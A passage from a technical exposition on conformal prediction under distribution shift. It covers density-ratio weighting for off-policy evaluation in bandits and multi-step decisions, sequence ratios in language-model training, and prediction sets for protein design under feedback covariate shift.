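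A test on web-search data had five actions, each recommending one of five websites to a user. The context contained 680 numbers, and the outcome was a relevance grade from 0 to 4. Coverage stayed between 89% and 91% as the new policy moved away from the old one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ordinary sets, which ignore the shift, still covered more than 90% of outcomes, and up to 96% at the largest shift.

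Coverage also differed widely between grades. In one run the sets covered 89.6% of outcomes overall, but only 53% of those with grade 1. Grade 4 made up nearly four-fifths of the test cases, and its 95% coverage kept the average up. Calibrating each grade separately fixed the problem and raised overall coverage to 94%.

### A continuous action and a growing shift

The most informative experiment used a continuous action, like a dose. The context x came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The old policy drew its action from a normal distribution with mean x/4 and standard deviation 1, and the new policy added a shift ε to that mean. The outcome was normal with mean a + x, where a is the action, and standard deviation 1. Taufiq and colleagues increased ε from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5, with 1,000 training cases, 5,000 calibration cases and ten repetitions at each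 value.

Up to a shift of 1.5, the estimated ratio gave coverage close to 90% and did about as well as the true one. The coverage of ordinary sets fell to 82% at a shift of 1 and 60% at a shift of 2. The table shows the coverage at the two largest shifts, taken from Taufiq's thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), and the average width of the sets.

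| Shift | Ratio | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | True | 96% | 7.57 |
| 2.0 | Estimated | 89% | 7.82 |
| 2.5 | True | 93% | 8.07 |
| 2.5 | Estimated | 85% | 8.45 |

Taufiq and colleagues describe both results with the estimated ratio as under-coverage. At a shift of 2, the shortfall is only one percentage point, with a margin of error of two points, so only the result at 2.5 is clear evidence of under-coverage.

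A shortage of effective data does not explain this failure. For a given context, the outcomes have a variance of 2 under both policies, and their means differ by ε. When ε is 2.5, the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions is ε²/4, or 1.6 nats, and the average squared outcome ratio is exp(ε²/2), or about 23. The 5,000 calibration cases therefore have an effective sample size of about 220, which is enough for a 90% set, and the sets built with the true ratio did reach their target coverage.

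The likely cause is the outcome model. For any context, the old policy chooses an action above the new policy's mean only 0.6% of the time, or in about six of the 1,000 training cases. The model therefore has almost no data on half of the actions the new policy would take, and it has to extrapolate. The divergence of 1.6 nats is far below the 20 nats at which Rhodes and colleagues expect classifiers to fail, but it was enough to cause problems here.

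The sets with the estimated ratio were wider on average than those with the true ratio and still covered less, so the extra width was in the wrong places. Even the sets with the true ratio were wider than necessary. The spread of outcomes for a given context doesn't depend on ε, so an ideal 90% interval would be about 4.65 wide at every shift. The sets were wider because the score measured how far an outcome was from the typical range under the old policy. To include the new policy's higher outcomes, the sets had to extend upwards and also downwards, where its outcomes rarely fall.

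### Matching logged actions to pseudo-actions

Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, calibrate prediction sets without a model of outcomes. They start from the idea of drawing a random "pseudo-action" for each old case and keeping the case only if its logged action matches. If the pseudo-actions come from the new policy, one might expect the remaining cases to look like cases from that policy.

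The matching trips generally don't have the mix of actions that the new policy would produce. In the courier example, a trip goes by A and matches with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and goes by B and matches with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Half of the matching trips are therefore on A, although the new software sends only 20% of parcels that way. Zhang and colleagues prove that this simple version works only if the new policy always picks the same action in a given context, or if the old policy picks every action equally often.

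They instead draw each pseudo-action with probability proportional to its action ratio. For the courier firm, this gives 0.25/4.25, or 6%, for A and 94% for B. About 4.7% of all trips then go by A and match, while 18.8% go by B and match, which is the correct mix of one to four. The chance of a match can differ between contexts, so each matching case also gets a weight of one divided by that chance. This weight depends only on the two policies, and the coverage guarantee is exact if the analyst knows both.

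When Zhang and colleagues repeated the four-action simulation, reweighting by the outcome ratio was sensitive to a wrong outcome model, and their own method was not. In a separate test with two actions, they created the wrong model by adding random noise to the true one. These tests show that a bad outcome model can ruin coverage, but they don't measure how often a carefully fitted model would be that bad. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on data from a short-video app, where the action was whether to show a user a pop-up window. Four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes, against a target of 90%.

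Matching becomes very wasteful as the number of actions grows. The chance that a case matches is

1 / Σ_a (π_new(a | x)/π_old(a | x)).

If the old policy chooses uniformly among m actions, the sum equals m whatever the new policy does, so only one case in m matches. The same happens if the two policies are identical and give every action a positive probability, since each of the m ratios is then 1. With a thousand actions, the analyst would discard 99.9% of the data even if the policies were identical. A finite threshold for 90% coverage requires at least nine equally weighted cases, which leads to the following numbers.

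| Actions | Average matches among 5,000 cases | Cases needed for nine matches on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 18 |
| 100 | 50 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 9,000,000 |

With a continuous action there are no exact matches at all, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case for future work.

They also offer a version that keeps every case and weights it by its chance of being selected. Multiplying this chance by the case's other weight gives exactly the action ratio. The action at the test point is unknown, so the test point's weight is the sum of the ratios for all possible actions. This is cautious because the sum is at least as large as the ratio for whichever action the policy takes.

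With a uniform old policy and 1,000 actions, the test point's weight is 1,000. The ratios of 5,000 calibration cases add up to about 5,000, well short of the 9,000 needed for a finite threshold. The largest single ratio would also be a safe weight, and it is sometimes much smaller. If the policies are identical, the largest ratio is 1 and the threshold is the ordinary one. But if the new policy always takes the same action, the largest ratio is also 1,000, and the threshold remains infinite.

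### Weighting by the outcome alone

An analyst can estimate the outcome ratio without a model of P(y | x, a), because the outcome ratio is an average of action ratios. If both policies are known, the analyst can compute the action ratio of every logged case and fit a regression that predicts it from the context and the outcome. Taufiq and colleagues proposed this in 2022 but did not test it.

In a later paper, they dropped the context as well. Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the average outcome under a new policy by weighting each logged outcome by the marginal ratio,

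w(y) = P_new(y)/P_old(y),

where both probabilities are averages over all contexts and actions. The regression now has just one input, y, however many actions there are.

Weighting by the marginal outcome ratio instead of the action ratio can remove a lot of unnecessary noise. Suppose a website changes which advertisements it shows, but its visitors are equally likely to click on any of them. The action ratios may be very large for some advertisements and close to zero for others, but the marginal ratio is 1 for every outcome, so the plain average of the old outcomes is already the right answer.

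With n cases and exact ratios, Taufiq and colleagues prove that the marginal ratio reduces the variance of the estimated average by

(1/n) · E_old[Var(action ratio | Y) · Y²].

For the courier firm, this reduces the variance of the estimated share of early parcels by 38%. The marginal ratio also does at least as well as weighting by categories of actions, a method designed for large action spaces. For example, that method replaces the probability of recommending a particular film with the probability of recommending any film of its genre. Unlike the marginal ratio, it assumes that only the genre affects the outcome.

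These proofs assume that the marginal ratio is known, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it by regressing the action ratios on y. If nobody recorded the old policy's probabilities, the analyst must first estimate the action ratios too. Any noise in the action ratios enters the regression. Taufiq and colleagues set aside separate training data for this regression. If there are only two possible outcomes, the regression averages the action ratios for each outcome, so using the same cases for the regression and the final estimate would give exactly the same answer as weighting by the action ratios, with no reduction in variance. Taufiq and colleagues did find better overall accuracy than existing methods on simulated and real data.

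Weighting by the marginal ratio w(y) also may not give prediction sets the right coverage. It gives the right mix of outcomes but not necessarily the right combinations of contexts and outcomes, and a score usually depends on both. The analyst could instead weight by the ratio of the score's new and old distributions, which is the average action ratio among old cases with the same score. Like w(y), this ratio can be estimated by a regression with one input.

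A regression with one input can still have too little data. If the old policy chose uniformly among 1,000 actions and the new policy always takes one of them, the action ratio is 1,000 for about one logged case in a thousand and zero for the rest. Among 5,000 cases, only about five have a ratio above zero, the same five that matching would keep. The regression can learn about outcomes under the new policy only from these cases.

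## Decisions over many steps: what an exact ratio costs

Two policies that barely differ at each step can differ greatly over a run of a hundred decisions. An analyst who knows both policies can compute the exact density ratio of a trajectory, which is the full record of states and actions. But this ratio can vary so much between trajectories that even a large calibration set has a very small effective sample size.

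### From one step to a hundred

A trajectory of H steps starts in a state s₁, where the policy chooses an action a₁, which leads to a state s₂, and so on. Its probability is

d(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · K(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · K(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H),

where d is the distribution of starting states and K is the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. Both policies face the same d and K, so these cancel, and the density ratio is the product of the action ratios:

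w = (π_new(a₁ | s₁)/π_old(a₁ | s₁)) · … · (π_new(a_H | s_H)/π_old(a_H | s_H)).

A language model writing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time is a special case. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added.

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio for one step is 1.2 or 0.8, and its average square under the old policy is 0.5 × 1.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.04. The steps are independent, so the product of the ratios over H steps has an average square of 1.04 to the power H.

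| Steps | Average squared ratio | KL divergence | Effective size of 1,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.02 nats | 962 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.2 nats | 676 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 nats | 20 |
| 500 | 3 × 10⁸ | 10 nats | far below 1 |

Over 100 steps, a typical trajectory under the old policy contains each action 50 times and has a ratio of 0.13. A typical trajectory under the new policy contains the favoured action 60 times and has a ratio of 7.5. The largest possible ratio is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million.

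Over 500 steps, the typical ratio under the new policy is about 24,000. Suppose a firm wants a 90% prediction set for a customer's rating of a finished reply of that length. For the threshold to be finite, the calibration ratios must add up to at least nine times 24,000. Since these ratios average 1, the firm needs more than 200,000 calibration trajectories.

Real policies usually depend on the state, so the ratio won't grow by the same factor at every step. But if the average squared ratio for one step is at least 1 + c in every state, the average squared ratio over H steps is at least (1 + c)ᴴ. To keep half of the effective data over 100 steps, the new policy's probabilities in the example could be no further apart than about 54% and 46%. Over 10,000 steps, the limit is 50.4% and 49.6%.

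### Chi-squared divergence and the tail average

The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the source distribution:

χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(w − 1)²] = E_P[w²] − 1.

The χ² divergence is 0.04 for one step of the example and about 50 for 100 steps. Over independent steps, the KL divergence adds while 1 + χ² multiplies, so the effective sample size can be too small to be useful even when the KL divergence is modest.

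Pournaderi's lower bound, described earlier, shows that no threshold rule can avoid the penalty measured by the chi-squared divergence. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) bounds how much data is enough, but its bound grows with the largest ratio and contains an unknown constant, so nobody could use it to certify a particular prediction set. Pournaderi's 2026 paper removes the constant and, in the main term, replaces the largest ratio with a tail average. For 95% sets, this is the average ratio over the 5% of the target distribution where the ratio is largest.

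In his example of a rare subgroup, this 5% consists of the subgroup, which is about 1% of the target and has a ratio of 21, and another 4% with a ratio of 0.99. The tail average is therefore 5.2.

The tail average matters because of how a quantile goes wrong. The threshold comes out too low when the calibration points above the correct threshold happen to carry too little weight. Those points represent only a share α of the target distribution, but they contribute most of the noise. In the worst case they are exactly the points with the largest ratios, and the variance that determines the error in coverage is

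α² · E_P[w²] + (1 − 2α) · α · (tail average),

divided by the number of calibration points. For the subgroup this gives 0.24 before the division, compared with 1.0 if one uses the maximum, so the analyst needs roughly a quarter as much data as the maximum suggests.

Pournaderi proves that this variance is exact for large samples when the largest scores all fall where the ratio is largest. If the scores are unrelated to the ratio, the variance drops to α(1 − α) · E_P[w²], the scale of the lower bound. Pournaderi leaves open whether another method could avoid the extra variance in the first case.

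For 100 binary choices and 90% sets, the tail average is about 370, far below the maximum of 83 million but well above the average squared ratio of 50. A calibration set of 1,000 trajectories therefore has an effective size of between 3 and 20, depending on where the model makes its errors. The optimizer's curse makes the lower figure a serious possibility.

The maximum ratio also remains in a smaller term of the bounds, which has little effect in the subgroup example but dominates for long trajectories. To guarantee 90% coverage for 95% of calibration samples, the bound requires at least 160 million trajectories of 100 binary choices. Clipping the ratio at 5,000 reduces this to roughly 30,000 and introduces a bias of less than 0.1 percentage points. Rejection sampling, an alternative that keeps each calibration point with a probability proportional to its ratio, would keep one trajectory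 in 83 million.

### Forecasting the profit of a small warehouse

The product is the right ratio if the trajectory is over and only its outcome is unknown. A forecast made before the first step requires the ratio for a starting state and an outcome, which is the product averaged over old trajectories with that start and outcome. This is the outcome ratio of the contextual bandit, except that many actions now precede each outcome.

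Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, built prediction sets with this ratio. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the distribution of the next state and reward. Their example was a warehouse that stores up to ten items, orders more each day and faces random demand. The outcome was total profit over 20 or 40 days. The old policy ordered a random amount 40% of the time and otherwise followed a good ordering rule. The new policies ordered at random between 15% and 65% of the time.

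Foffano and colleagues considered three ways to estimate the ratio. The first was to fit a model of the warehouse and simulate both policies, but almost no simulated trajectory would have exactly the right total. The second was to train a neural network to predict the product from the start and the total, but over long horizons most products are near zero and a few are enormous, so the network tends to learn to output zero. The third, which they used, was to group the training trajectories by start and total and average the product in each group. This is possible only when the start and the total can each take a limited number of values.

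For the new policies at either end of the range, the average squared product is about 56 over 20 days and 3,200 over 40 days. Averaging within groups reduces the variation, but the worst-case guarantee for these averages still requires an impractical amount of data. For 40 days and a new policy that orders at random 15% of the time, guaranteeing that every ratio is estimated to within 0.1 would require more than a trillion training trajectories for each combination of start and total.

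The experimental results were much better than that bound suggests. With a 90% target and a 20-day horizon, a symmetric score kept its coverage for every new policy, but only by widening the intervals, which stayed centred on the old policy's typical profit. (Taufiq and colleagues' sets for a continuous action had the same defect.) Foffano and colleagues therefore used separate thresholds for unusually low and high profits, each missing at most 5% of outcomes. This let the interval move towards the new policy's profits and made it shorter for policies far from the old one.

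They also tested intervals from weighted quantiles of old profits, averaged over resampled data, without a conformal correction. Coverage fell quickly as the policies moved apart, and over 40 days these intervals reached their target coverage only when the policies were almost the same. This supports the conformal correction, but the warehouse is small enough for grouping to work, while most processes have too many possible totals for it.

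### Exact ratios for several agents

In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues (2024) avoid estimating the ratio by predicting more than they need. They want a set that contains the future paths of several agents after one of them changes its policy. They know that agent's old and new policies, but not how the others choose their actions or how the environment responds.

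The prediction set covers the agent's future actions as well as everyone's paths. Including the actions makes all the unknown parts of the density ratio cancel, leaving the product of the agent's action ratios. Any set that contains the paths and actions together 95% of the time contains the paths at least that often, so the analyst can drop the actions at the end.

The future actions are unknown at prediction time, however, so the test point's ratio is unknown too. Computing a separate threshold for every candidate trajectory is infeasible because the trajectories have up to 72 dimensions. Kuipers and colleagues instead use a single test weight, the largest ratio among the trajectories that belong in the set. A larger test weight can only raise the threshold, so this is safe if they find the true maximum. They search for it by simulating trajectories with a learned model, but the search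 can miss it.

In the first experiment by Kuipers and colleagues, three agents moved around a plane and tried to cover three landmarks. After observing 9 steps, the method predicted the next 8 or 12. The new policy gave one agent an extra tendency to move down, with a probability between 10% and 30%. Ordinary 95% prediction sets lost up to 20 percentage points of coverage. Reweighted sets kept 95% coverage until that probability reached 20%, then fell below 95%, but by much less than the ordinary sets. Kuipers and colleagues attribute the reweighted sets' shortfall to a search that underestimated the largest ratio.

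Some of the reweighted sets were infinite. With 12-step predictions, the set was infinite for 1% of test cases at the weakest shift and 5% to 7% at the others. With 8-step predictions, no sets were infinite at the two weakest shifts, and about 5% to 7% were at the others.

A second experiment, with three simulated racing cars and predictions four steps ahead, is a weak test because the shift had little effect on coverage. Even when one car's share of random actions rose from 20% to 70%, ordinary sets covered 93.0% of outcomes. Reweighting raised this to 95.5%, with a threshold about 10% higher on average. Kuipers and colleagues mention that larger shifts can make the ratio extremely large and the sets trivial, but they left those results out for lack of space.

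### Replacing the product with state frequencies

An analyst who predicts only what happens next, from the current state and action, can avoid multiplying action ratios across all the steps. The ratio is then a state factor times an action factor. The state factor compares how often the two policies visit the state at that step. It equals the product of earlier action ratios, averaged over all old trajectories that reach the state at that step. If many different histories lead to the same state, averaging removes most of the variation in this product.

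If the state in the two-action example records only the previous choice, the state factor is 1.2 or 0.8, however long the trajectory is. The average squared ratio for the state and the next action is then 1.04², or 1.08, compared with 3 × 10⁸ for a full trajectory of 500 steps.

This doesn't help with whole texts, because only one history leads to each unfinished text, so the state factor for the 500th token is the product of the previous 499 ratios. An analyst could replace the text with a short summary, but only if the summary contained everything that affects the outcome.

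Knowing both policies is also not enough to compute the state factor. If the analyst has states from a simulator or a small trial of the new policy, a classifier can estimate the ratio, but this is harder when the two state distributions are far apart or high-dimensional, as in the earlier cases. Without such states, the analyst has to use the old data to infer which states the new policy would reach, which requires assumptions about the environment.

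Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, predict the total reward over an unlimited future, discounted by a factor γ per step. From each logged state, they add the rewards from the next k steps to a model's estimate of the rest. The weight combines a short product of k action ratios with one state ratio, which compares the distribution of states where new trajectories start to the distribution of all logged states. Both kinds of state are already in the data.

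Their bound on lost coverage has two parts. One is the average error in the weights, as in Lei and Candès's penalty, and it tends to grow with k. The other reflects errors in the model of later rewards and shrinks in proportion to γ^(k/2), because those rewards matter less. (The bound holds only in the limit of a large calibration set.)

In a test with two states and γ = 0.8, the old policy switched between the states with probabilities 0.4 and 0.8, and the new one with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7. With a target of 90%, coverage under the new policy was 87% for k = 1, 91% for k = 2 and 94% for k = 8. The average interval length grew from 7.57 at k = 1 to 9.26 at k = 8. Gan and colleagues recommend k = 2 or 3 for this problem.

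They also compared their method with Foffano and colleagues' over 20 steps and found that theirs had better coverage and shorter intervals. I would not read this as strong evidence against the full product.

The shift was mild, with an average squared product of about 2 to 3 over the 20 steps. The competing ratio came from a linear regression, which is poorly suited to a product of many terms.

### Sequence ratios in the training of language models

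The same product appears in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The answers often come from a slightly older version of the model, so the training program weights them by a density ratio. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the ratios for whole sequences can span several orders of magnitude on long agentic traces, which are records of a model working through a task in many steps. A few samples can then dominate the average.

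*Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard response of weighting each token by its own ratio, without multiplying ratios across tokens. This is stable but biased, because it ignores how likely each policy was to generate the preceding text. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes multiplying the ratios only up to the current token. That corrects for the earlier text and leaves out the noise from later tokens, but the product still includes many ratios towards the end of an answer.

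Other methods shrink the product. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes GSPO, which stabilises the sequence ratio by adjusting it for length. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that even a product over a few tokens greatly increased the variance. It replaced the product with a weighted sum of log ratios that gives nearby tokens more influence.

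These compromises may work well in training, but they don't restore the coverage of a prediction set. Suppose an analyst adjusts for length by taking the 100th root of the ratio for 100 binary choices. The typical ratio under the new policy falls from 7.5 to 1.02, and the typical ratio under the old policy rises from 0.13 to 0.98. All the weights are nearly equal, so the threshold is almost the same as without weights.

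With the full product, even a small change per token greatly reduces the effective sample size. If two language models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, they differ by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Each effective calibration text then requires at least 22,000 actual ones. The alternative is to keep the new policy close to the old one by design, for example by capping the ratio between their probabilities.

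### One model, two sets of probabilities

A language model's ratio is exact in theory, since the model assigns a probability to every token. In practice, developers usually generate text with one program, the inference engine, and train the model with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model parameters. They round numbers differently and add them in a different order.

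*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the probabilities token by token. The average difference in a training batch was small, but for some tokens it reached 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. In some places the two programs also gave the highest probability to different tokens.

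Small errors in log probabilities add up over a text. If they are independent and typically about 0.001 per token, they total about 0.03 over 1,000 tokens, which changes the ratio by about 3%. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1, and the ratio is wrong by a factor of 2.7. A single token with a probability of 0.5 in one program and 0.005 in the other changes the ratio by a factor of 100. An error cancels in the weighted quantile only if it is the same for every text.

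Rounding is only one source of mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists differences in model version, retokenization (converting tokens to text and back, which can split the text differently) and adjustments during sampling. Passing on the original tokens avoids retokenization. Remedies for rounding include a different number format and low-level routines whose results don't depend on how many requests the computer processes together.

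For a prediction set, the analyst should record the probabilities from which the calibration texts were sampled. The new model did not write those texts, so the analyst must calculate its probabilities for them separately, using the deployed model's software and sampling settings.

Sampling adjustments can also destroy overlap. Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. Suppose the old policy used this method, and the new policy gives the excluded tokens a combined probability of 1% at each step. The chance that a 500-token text contains no excluded tokens is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The old policy could therefore never have produced more than 99% of the new policy's texts, and no calibration text can represent them.

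## Protein and molecule design: densities that cannot be computed

Protein engineers often measure a property such as brightness for a few hundred proteins, train a model on the results, and use it to propose new amino acid sequences that should do better. Before paying for the laboratory work, they would like a prediction set for each proposal. Density ratios can provide one, but the policy that proposes the sequences depends on the same measurements the engineers want to use for calibration. Its probabilities are also often known only up to a constant, or not at all.

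### A policy that depends on the calibration data

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation feedback covariate shift. The n measured inputs are drawn independently from a source distribution p, and the test input is drawn from a new distribution q(x; D) that depends on the measurements D. The distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same, since a protein's brightness does not depend on why somebody made it. Any rule can determine q from D, as long as the order of the measurements does not matter.

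Under feedback covariate shift, unlike ordinary covariate shift, the target distribution depends on the calibration data, because different measurements would have led to a different model and a different policy.

The engineer can avoid the difficulty by training the model on one part of the data and calibrating on the other. The policy is then fixed before calibration begins, so ordinary weighted conformal prediction applies. But an engineer with only 96 measurements may not want to set half of them aside. Full conformal prediction uses every measurement for both training and calibration, but it requires retraining the model. To decide whether an outcome y belongs in the prediction set for a test input x, the analyst adds the pair (x, y) to the data and scores each point with a model trained on all the others.

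The weights follow from the same argument as before. Put the n measured proteins and (x, y) in one pile, and ask how likely it is that protein zᵢ was the test point. The rest of the pile, including (x, y), would then have been the training data, and the policy trained on it would have picked xᵢ. With D₋ᵢ for the pile without zᵢ, the weight of zᵢ is proportional to

vᵢ = q(xᵢ; D₋ᵢ) / p(xᵢ).

Removing the test point leaves the real training data, so its weight comes from the policy that the engineer ran. Each of the other weights comes from a hypothetical policy trained with one real measurement replaced by the candidate. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that these weights give at least the nominal coverage for any model and any sample size, if there is overlap.

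### A library of 8,192 fluorescent proteins

Testing the method required knowing the true outcome for any protein a policy might propose. The test therefore used a published dataset built from two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Taking the amino acid of one parent or the other at each position gives 2¹³ = 8,192 sequences, and the dataset contains the brightness of each at a red and a blue wavelength.

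In each trial, they drew 96, 192 or 384 sequences at random and fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Its features were the 13 positions and all 78 pairs of positions. The policy then picked one new sequence with probability

q(x; D) = exp(λ · μ_D(x)) / Z_D, where Z_D = Σ exp(λ · μ_D(x′)).

Here μ_D(x) is the predicted brightness, and the sum runs over all 8,192 sequences. With λ = 0 every sequence is equally likely, and larger values put more probability on the sequences with the highest predicted brightness. Fannjiang and colleagues tried λ = 0, 2, 4 and 6, ran 2,000 trials for each setting, and added simulated measurement noise to each brightness value.

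For blue fluorescence, coverage of the 90% sets was never much above 90%. It was highest, at 92.4%, with 96 measurements and λ = 6. At λ = 4 and above, many designed proteins had a brightness of around 1.5, while most of the library was below 0.5.

The intervals widened as λ grew. With 96 measurements and λ = 4, or with up to 192 measurements and λ = 6, many contained the full range of brightness in the library. A rough calculation shows why. At λ = 6, a sequence with a predicted brightness of 1.5 is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely as one with a prediction of 0.5. If the test point had a prediction of 1.5 and all 96 measured sequences had predictions of 0.5, the measured sequences' weights would add up to about a quarter of the test point's weight. A 90% set can exclude outcomes only if the measured sequences' total weight is at least nine times the test point's.

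An engineer can use the intervals to choose λ by checking what share of the designs have an interval entirely above the brightness of one of the parent proteins. For red fluorescence, this share fell beyond λ = 2, although the model's predictions kept rising, so choosing by predictions alone would favor a high λ. For blue fluorescence, the share kept growing up to λ = 6.

As a shortcut, Fannjiang and colleagues also calculated every weight from the policy that actually ran, as if it had been fixed in advance. This has no guarantee under feedback covariate shift, and it often gave wider intervals than necessary. The difference was smaller with more data, a lower λ or a stronger penalty in the regression, because replacing one measurement then changes the policy less.

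### A sum over every possible sequence

The library was small enough to calculate these weights exactly. Z_D, the policy's normalising constant, changes with every left-out protein and every candidate brightness. Fannjiang and colleagues checked 111 candidate values, from 0 to 2.2 in steps of 0.02. With 384 measurements, a single interval therefore required about 43,000 constants, each a sum of 8,192 terms. A computer can easily handle the resulting 350 million terms.

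When every position can hold any of the 20 amino acids, the sum has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, terms for sequences of length 10, and about 10¹³⁰ terms for length 100, which is more than any computer could add up. At a billion terms per second, computing one constant for length 10 would take nearly three hours, and computing 43,000 of them would take about 14 years.

Density ratios can be useful even for proteins of realistic length, because the analyst often doesn't need the normalizing constant.

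### When the constant cancels

If the engineer splits the data, there is one fixed source distribution p and one fixed model μ. The density ratio is

w(x) = exp(λ · μ(x)) / (Z · p(x)).

The factor 1/Z is the same for every calibration protein and for the test protein, so it cancels in the weighted quantile. With 100 calibration proteins, the engineer must evaluate the model 101 times, whether the proteins have 10 amino acids or 100. An unknown constant in p would also cancel. The size of the sequence space therefore doesn't prevent the correction here, although the exact weights may still be very unequal.

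The constant does not cancel if it depends on the context. Suppose a laboratory designs proteins for two targets and pools the calibration data. Each target has two candidate proteins, whose predicted qualities are both 0 for the first target and both 2 for the second. With λ = 1, the new policy picks each candidate with probability one half for both targets. If the old policy did the same, every density ratio is 1. But an analyst who left out the constants would give the proteins for the second target a weight of e², or about 7.4, and those for the first a weight of 1.

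In full conformal prediction, the constant depends on the candidate outcome as well as on the left-out protein. Adding a very bright candidate to the training data can raise the model's predictions for many other sequences, which increases Z. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest estimating the constants from random draws when the space is too large for exact sums. The analyst only needs the ratios between constants, and for two training sets D and D′,

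Z_D / Z_D′ = average of exp(λ · (μ_D(x) − μ_D′(x))) over sequences x drawn from q(x; D′).

If the training sets differ by a single measurement, the two models usually make similar predictions, and a moderate number of draws may be enough. If the models disagree strongly, a few draws can dominate the average.

Pooling data from several earlier rounds causes another problem. If half of the calibration proteins came from one policy and half from another, the density of the pool is

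p(x) = ½ · exp(λ · μ₁(x))/Z₁ + ½ · exp(λ · μ₂(x))/Z₂.

The two constants appear inside a sum, so neither factors out. An error in Z₁ would distort the weights most for proteins to which the first policy assigned high probability.

Some models make the normalizing constant easy to compute even for long proteins. If the predicted quality is a sum of one term per position, its exponential is a product of one factor per position. For a protein with 100 positions, the sum over all sequences is then a product of 100 sums of 20 terms each, so it takes 2,000 terms instead of 10¹³⁰. The fluorescence model includes terms for pairs of positions, so its sum doesn't factor this way.

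Autoregressive models, which choose one amino acid at a time, are more flexible because each choice can depend on all the earlier ones. The model still only has to normalise over 20 options at each position. The probability of a whole protein is the product of the probabilities of these choices, as it is for text from a language model. But if the engineer then multiplies the model's probabilities by exp(λ · μ(x)) to favour proteins with high predicted quality, the new distribution needs a normalising constant summed over all possible proteins, which is again difficult to compute.

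### Virus shells and a policy with a simple density

An engineer can also choose a policy whose probabilities are easy to compute. Fannjiang and colleagues did this in a second experiment, on the protein shells of a virus that can carry gene therapies into cells. The shells differed at seven neighbouring amino acids, encoded by 21 DNA letters. A neural network trained on about 7.6 million measured sequences predicted how well each shell would package its genetic cargo.

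The ideal policy was again proportional to exp(λ · μ(x)). They replaced it with a policy that picks each of the 21 letters independently, and fitted the letter probabilities to minimize the KL divergence between the two policies. The probability of a sequence is then a product of 21 known numbers. The source probabilities were also known, because the library's makers had drawn each letter with fixed probabilities.

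There was enough data to split, so they calibrated on 10,000 sequences held out of training, and repeated the procedure 500 times. They used randomised sets, which aim for exactly 90% coverage instead of at least 90%. Average coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7.

The sets were less useful at high λ. The share of infinite sets was close to zero up to λ = 4 but exceeded 17% at λ = 7. To get test cases with known outcomes, Fannjiang and colleagues used rejection sampling to draw sequences that followed the new policy from 990,000 measured ones. This left several thousand sequences at λ = 1 but fewer than ten in some cases at λ = 7.

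### When the policy is an optimiser

Many design programs don't sample from a formula. In Bayesian optimisation, a common method for expensive experiments, a model predicts the outcome of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the program runs the experiment with the highest score.

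Once the data are fixed, such a program gives probability 1 to one protein and 0 to all others. The density ratio is therefore zero for every calibration protein other than the chosen one, and the prediction set usually contains every outcome. If the inputs are continuous, like the temperature of a reaction, the policy has no density.

Many optimisers start from a random sequence and improve it step by step, so their output varies from run to run. The probability of a particular output is the total probability of all the starting points and random steps that lead to it. There is usually no formula for this total, so an engineer can generate as many designs as they like but can't calculate the probability of any of them.

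Fannjiang and colleagues point out that the engineer can at least run the program many times and estimate its density from the outputs. These simulated designs are much cheaper than ordinary data because they need no laboratory work. The approach is promising if the designs come from a small set or follow a simple pattern. But a million runs provide very little information about the density of a protein that the program produces once in a billion runs, and the earlier counting argument for sequences shows that even an enormous sample can be uninformative without further assumptions.

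Another option is to replace the maximum with a random draw, choosing x with probability proportional to exp(λ · u(x)), where u is the acquisition function. The policy's density is then known up to a constant. As λ grows, the policy approaches the original optimiser and the density ratios become more extreme.

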